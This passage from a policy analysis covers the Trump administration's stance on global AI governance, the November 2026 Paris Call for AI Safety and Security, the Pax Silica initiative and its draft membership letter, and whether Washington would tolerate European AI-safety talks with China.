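The administration's position on global governance hardened over the following year. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. China and most European countries voted in favour, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, so the stated US objection was to the UN's role rather than to Europe voting with China.

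Kratsios led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit later that month. He rejected global governance of AI, arguing that countries would not get the benefits of adopting it under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combines this position with an offer to let countries build on American technology, keep sensitive data within their borders and have their own leading AI companies included in American export packages. Kratsios urged countries to seek strategic autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. The release does not mention China.

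The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, which was voluntary, dealt mostly with access to AI and its benefits, and set up no regulator. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Washington is willing to sign a statement alongside Beijing. The same administration had refused the Paris statement but accepted this declaration, whose content it liked better.

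American officials have also said that some international coordination might be useful. On 1 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he described an active conversation about coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which he called "real-world harms". He said the administration had not yet decided what to do.

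Helberg's list covers some of what European officials would want to discuss with China, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, but leaves out the loss of control over advanced systems. Nextgov presents his remarks as being about allies, so they can't be read as permission for a European channel with Beijing. By September, however, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China itself, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), published just before the 2026 US–China AI dialogue began.

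The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, which made it the broadest forum so far for Europeans and Chinese to discuss AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the American presence as "working level". Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

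The administration sent only an adviser, but it could have stayed away, as it has from other UN bodies. It probably wanted to put its view on record without treating the meeting as very important. Safety may not have been other governments' main interest either. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

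### The Paris Call, November 2026

France tried again on 9 November 2026, this time with a text much more concerned with safety. Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main commitments:

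- **Common evaluation.** The signatories will develop a shared framework for testing frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose known risks, support independent testing where appropriate and keep the means to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage.
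- **Alerts.** Governments and companies will work towards faster sharing of information about serious incidents and towards common ways of classifying them. Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States, Germany or the EU as an institution, though the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed.

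Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign the Call. China didn't sign either, and published accounts of the meeting mention no Chinese official. The Call is therefore a poor example of Europe working with China, but a useful comparison with February 2025, when China signed an earlier Paris text and the United States did not.

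Washington has made no known public statement explaining the decision. The second commitment is the most likely obstacle, because signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. By contrast, the French group CeSIA thought the Call, which contains no shared limits on risk, was too weak.

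The third commitment should have been easier for Washington to accept, since Bessent had proposed incident alerts to China in September. He probably doesn't object to such alerts in themselves. He may prefer a bilateral arrangement whose terms the United States can negotiate itself, or he may have had no authority to sign a text with so much else in it. The Call remains open to new signatories, including China and the United States. But ten days later in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI rules, Euronews reported, so an American signature looks unlikely for now.

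## Does Washington expect Europe to choose between American and Chinese partners?

The Trump administration wants Europe to side with it on technology. In summer 2026 the State Department went further and drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not also belong to a rival AI organisation. No serving American official appears to have extended that demand to AI safety engagement with China. Predicting how Washington would react to a European safety channel therefore depends partly on interpreting texts about supply chains and memberships.

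### What American officials told Europe in 2026

Jacob Helberg of the State Department urged Europe to align with the United States in a Brussels appearance on 1 April, and spent much of his time on European rules. He called the AI Act "a sweeping regulatory framework for an industry Europe does not yet have". He also said that removing the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms combine user data and favour their own products, would solve "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic AI leadership, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026).

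Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, set similar conditions that month. He said the United States "would love Europe to partner with us" against China in the AI race. But Europeans would need access to data centres and hardware, and would have to stop "punishing the companies" that supply them, according to The Star's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'*.

On 5 June Puzder put it more starkly. "We're in an AI war with China," he told a conference in Brussels, and he thought it important for Western civilisation that the United States win. He warned that if China won, it might use its technological edge to coerce Europe, and that Europe was too far behind to catch up alone. Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026) shows that he was responding to newly published EU plans to rely less on American and Asian technology, partly by favouring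 European firms in sensitive public contracts. Puzder was worried about Europe "decoupling" from the United States.

A week later, on 12 June, his own government made that case less persuasive when it cited national security and blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide. The administration lifted the ban before the end of the month, but by then Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, had concluded that the United States held a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies.

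In a cable of 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave American diplomats a reply to concerns about a kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button,'" he wrote, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Rubio argued that pausing narrow uses of a model, or asking for 30 days of testing before its release, did not amount to a kill switch. This doesn't really answer the European worry, because the June ban did cut off users in allied countries and the cable did not specifically mention that ban.

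Rubio also wanted diplomats to argue that a country would waste money and effort by developing its own competing AI from scratch. He wanted them to present American infrastructure as something a country could own: "They build it. It's yours." The White House had made a similar promise of "real AI sovereignty" in New Delhi in February. Reuters' account of the cable mentions no instruction about European talks with China.

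### How the EU joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the administration's main way of aligning allies on AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel launched it in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and coordinate against dumping and overcapacity. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not name China, bar members from joining other groups or provide a way to expel them.

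France held up the EU's entry into the initiative. On 27 March, the member states' representatives failed to authorise the Commission to open negotiations, because France would have voted against it. Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, reported French fears that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and that its governance centred too much on Washington.

The Commission had offered enough guarantees by early June. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes the main ones. The declaration was not legally binding and left the EU free to make its own rules. The Commission would consult the member states before Pax Silica meetings and protect European unity, since some governments feared that Washington might try to divide them. Export controls and foreign investment screening would stay under existing EU law. The reported guarantees don't mention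 relations with Beijing.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in Washington on 25 June. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to "tech sovereignty", the policy that had worried Puzder three weeks earlier. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined individually, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Britain and Sweden had already joined. France was not among the ten new partners that Tanner and colleagues list.

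It is hard to say how much leverage this gives Washington. Marco Perugini argues in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that leaving will become harder even without a legal obligation to stay, because of a proposed $250 million minerals fund, shared training programmes and the risk that outsiders will look like less reliable partners when chips are scarce. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, finds few tangible results so far. Bean's assessment seems more accurate for now, because the EU wants advanced chips most, and the Commission believes that a separate EU–US statement of August 2025 already guarantees them.

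### Who signed the AI Opportunity Statement?

The United States and 34 others signed a second, looser text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and back "trusted AI models", open and closed. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The joint statement doesn't mention China or rule out other partnerships either.

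Italy signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the Pax Silica summit, according to Zazoom's *L'Italia firma la Joint Statement on AI Opportunity al vertice Pax Silica* (2026). Estonia probably signed it too. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Foreign Ministry, describes the country as a Pax Silica observer that signed a declaration on AI, which fits the joint statement better than the supply-chain declaration.

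The EU itself probably did not sign the AI Opportunity Statement, because the Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration but did not mention the statement. Most accounts also refer to 35 "countries", but this is weak evidence because officials use the word loosely. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), for example, refers to 35 "countries and regions" at the summit. The authoritative source is the list of signatories that the State Department published on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

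### The draft letter

Who signed matters because of a letter that the State Department addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters revealed the letter on 14 August. In a passage quoted by the Jerusalem Post, which carried the Reuters story, the department wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that a country cannot combine it with "membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

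So the warning concerns a different text from the one its addressees signed. It would remind Estonia, an observer, of a commitment Estonia never made, and it may not be sent to the EU, which did make that commitment.

The draft letter does not name China, but a US official told Reuters anonymously that "you can't have it both ways". The official doubted that a country could be a credible partner for Washington while also joining a Chinese project built around "a competing vision for AI". Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June, bringing large reserves of critical minerals, and then joined WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation founded in July. No other country was known to belong to both.

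The State Department does not appear to have confirmed sending the letter, and there is no known report that anyone received it, though diplomats can deliver such a message privately. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials might still change it. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, published on 7 September, describes Kazakhstan as still the only country in both groups and says it reportedly faced requests to choose between them. This may refer to an actual American approach or only to the Reuters story.

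The most recent Pax Silica text has a narrower group of signatories. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology, including know-how and production processes, from illicit transfer. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* lists Britain as the only European signatory. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no automatic trade restrictions. Most of the ten had been in Pax Silica from the start or joined soon after, so the EU's absence may reflect the fact that it joined late more than any distrust.

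### Three test cases

Suppose a European state such as Greece joined WAICO. Greece has signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so the draft letter would apply almost exactly as it does to Kazakhstan, and Greece would risk exclusion. Greek diplomats could reply that the declaration they signed contains no such rule, and that nobody can yet tell whether WAICO's expectations "conflict" with Washington's, because by November only China had approved the founding agreement. These are good arguments about the text, but Washington doesn't need a legal basis to stop inviting Greece to its projects. France takes part only through the EU's signature, so if France joined WAICO, it's unclear whether the warning would apply to Paris, to Brussels or to neither.

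The letter's wording does not cover an EU safety dialogue with Beijing, because a dialogue has no members and comparing tests for biological weapons risks doesn't duplicate a coalition on supply chains. The two could come closer to overlapping if the dialogue grew into a permanent institution, such as the joint testing centre that the Tongji University professor proposed, and especially if it started recommending standards. The Pax Silica Declaration's passage on sensitive technologies is more relevant, but it concerns what European officials might give away in the talks and does not stop them from meeting.

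Neither text covers a European agency testing Chinese open-weight models, since the agency can do so without contacting China or joining anything. The AI Opportunity Statement favours open models as long as they are "trusted", and testing is an obvious way to find out whether a model deserves trust. The texts leave open what happens after the test. If a good result led a ministry to adopt the model, American officials would probably object to the adoption, though not to the testing, because Pax Silica aims to reduce reliance on Chinese AI. A bad result would help Washington's case against that reliance.

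### Views in Congress

Helberg used much stronger language before a congressional committee than in Brussels. According to New India Abroad, he told its members that he had come to speak "about survival", and that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. His remarks show how the administration sells Pax Silica to legislators, but not what the legislators think.

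The House Select Committee on China has taken positions on Chinese technology that affect Europe. In April 2025 it published a report calling DeepSeek a serious threat to American national security. That October it called for the United States and its allies to ban more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after finding that Chinese companies had spent about $38 billion in a year with five suppliers, including ASML of the Netherlands. Both reports deal with products and exports. The committee took no position in them on European safety talks, and it would be a mistake to infer one, because a member of Congress could want tighter controls on ASML and still think that Europeans should warn Beijing about a dangerous model. The administration itself combines export controls with talks.

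### Arguments against a separate European channel

Americans already make arguments about technology that could be used against European talks with China on AI safety. None of the people below seems to have applied them to such talks.

**It would divide the allies.** Joseph Coniglio of ITIF said in 2025 that Europe and the United States "have no choice but to work together" if the West is to stay ahead in technology and economic power. On AI safety, the worry would be that Beijing could offer Brussels an easier deal than it offers Washington and then use one against the other. But Europeans have the same worry about the Americans. Some EU governments raised it before joining Pax Silica, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reads the US National Security Strategy as treating a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

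**Engagement with China could leak know-how.** Vice President Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft. The risk of leaks is the strongest of the three arguments against a British channel with China, because the AI Security Institute has early access to American models. Britain has also signed the San Francisco text on protecting know-how.

US officials could object that European engagement with China on AI safety would give Beijing legitimacy. The anonymous official quoted by Reuters came closest to this argument, objecting to countries lending their names to China's competing vision, but no named official seems to have made it about Europe. It would also be an awkward argument for this administration, since a state visit to Washington and a standing AI dialogue with the United States give Xi more recognition than a meeting with the Commission would.

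### Arguments for tolerating one

The best argument that European talks with China could help Washington extends a point made by Jeannette Chu, a former export control officer. Chu values American talks with China because they show where China is going. She was not talking about Europe, but if she is right, European officials who meet different people in Beijing could learn things that Americans don't, which would help Washington if they shared them.

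Others warn against pressing allies too hard. Edward Fishman, who runs the geoeconomics centre at the Council on Foreign Relations, sympathised with the security reasons for June's restrictions on Anthropic's models but told Reuters that the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies made its technology hard to sell. Bean, a fellow at ORF America, thinks partners need to see clear benefits from Pax Silica or some may choose less secure AI. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes a similar warning from the China analyst Rui Ma, who contrasted American control over supply chains with China's offer of open technology and pointed out that alliances are not permanent.

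All three were discussing technology and economic pressure, but their point arguably applies more strongly to safety talks, where the United States would lose goodwill to stop something that does it little harm. If Washington objects to a European ministry buying a Chinese model, it at least protects a market for American companies. It's less obvious what it would gain by stopping the same ministry from discussing how the model might fail.

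### Does Washington deny Europe what it does itself?

This charge is not literally true. The administration has not told Europe to avoid safety talks with China, which Bessent himself has been holding since September. The draft letter asks partners only to stay out of WAICO, which the United States has not joined either.

The charge is stronger in practice. A Commission official who reads about an "AI war" and a letter demanding that countries choose may well decide that a safety dialogue is not worth the trouble, even though the texts permit it. Bessent, by contrast, doesn't have to worry about how Washington will react. American officials could easily remove the doubt by saying that AI safety engagement is acceptable, but they are not known to have done so publicly.

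US officials would probably reply that the United States bargains from technical strength and Europe does not. Bessent has called the United States and China the top two AI powers, and Puzder thinks Europe cannot catch up alone. This argument is fairly convincing when applied to incident alerts, because the leading laboratories are mostly outside Europe.

That argument is weaker for other subjects, because a government doesn't need a leading laboratory to test an open-weight model or ask how China's military keeps humans in control. Europe's weakness also makes its talks safer in one respect, since European officials have fewer secrets about frontier models to give away, apart from those that American companies share with them.

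A stronger reply would be that Beijing has less reason to accept a demanding alert system from Washington if it can win recognition as a responsible AI power through friendly but vague talks in Brussels. This assumes that China values European recognition enough for it to matter, and that the Europeans would ask for little in return. The second assumption is at least plausible, given how general the French declaration of 2024 was. But if this is what worries American officials, they would do better to agree on a common list of requests with the Europeans than to ask them to stay away.
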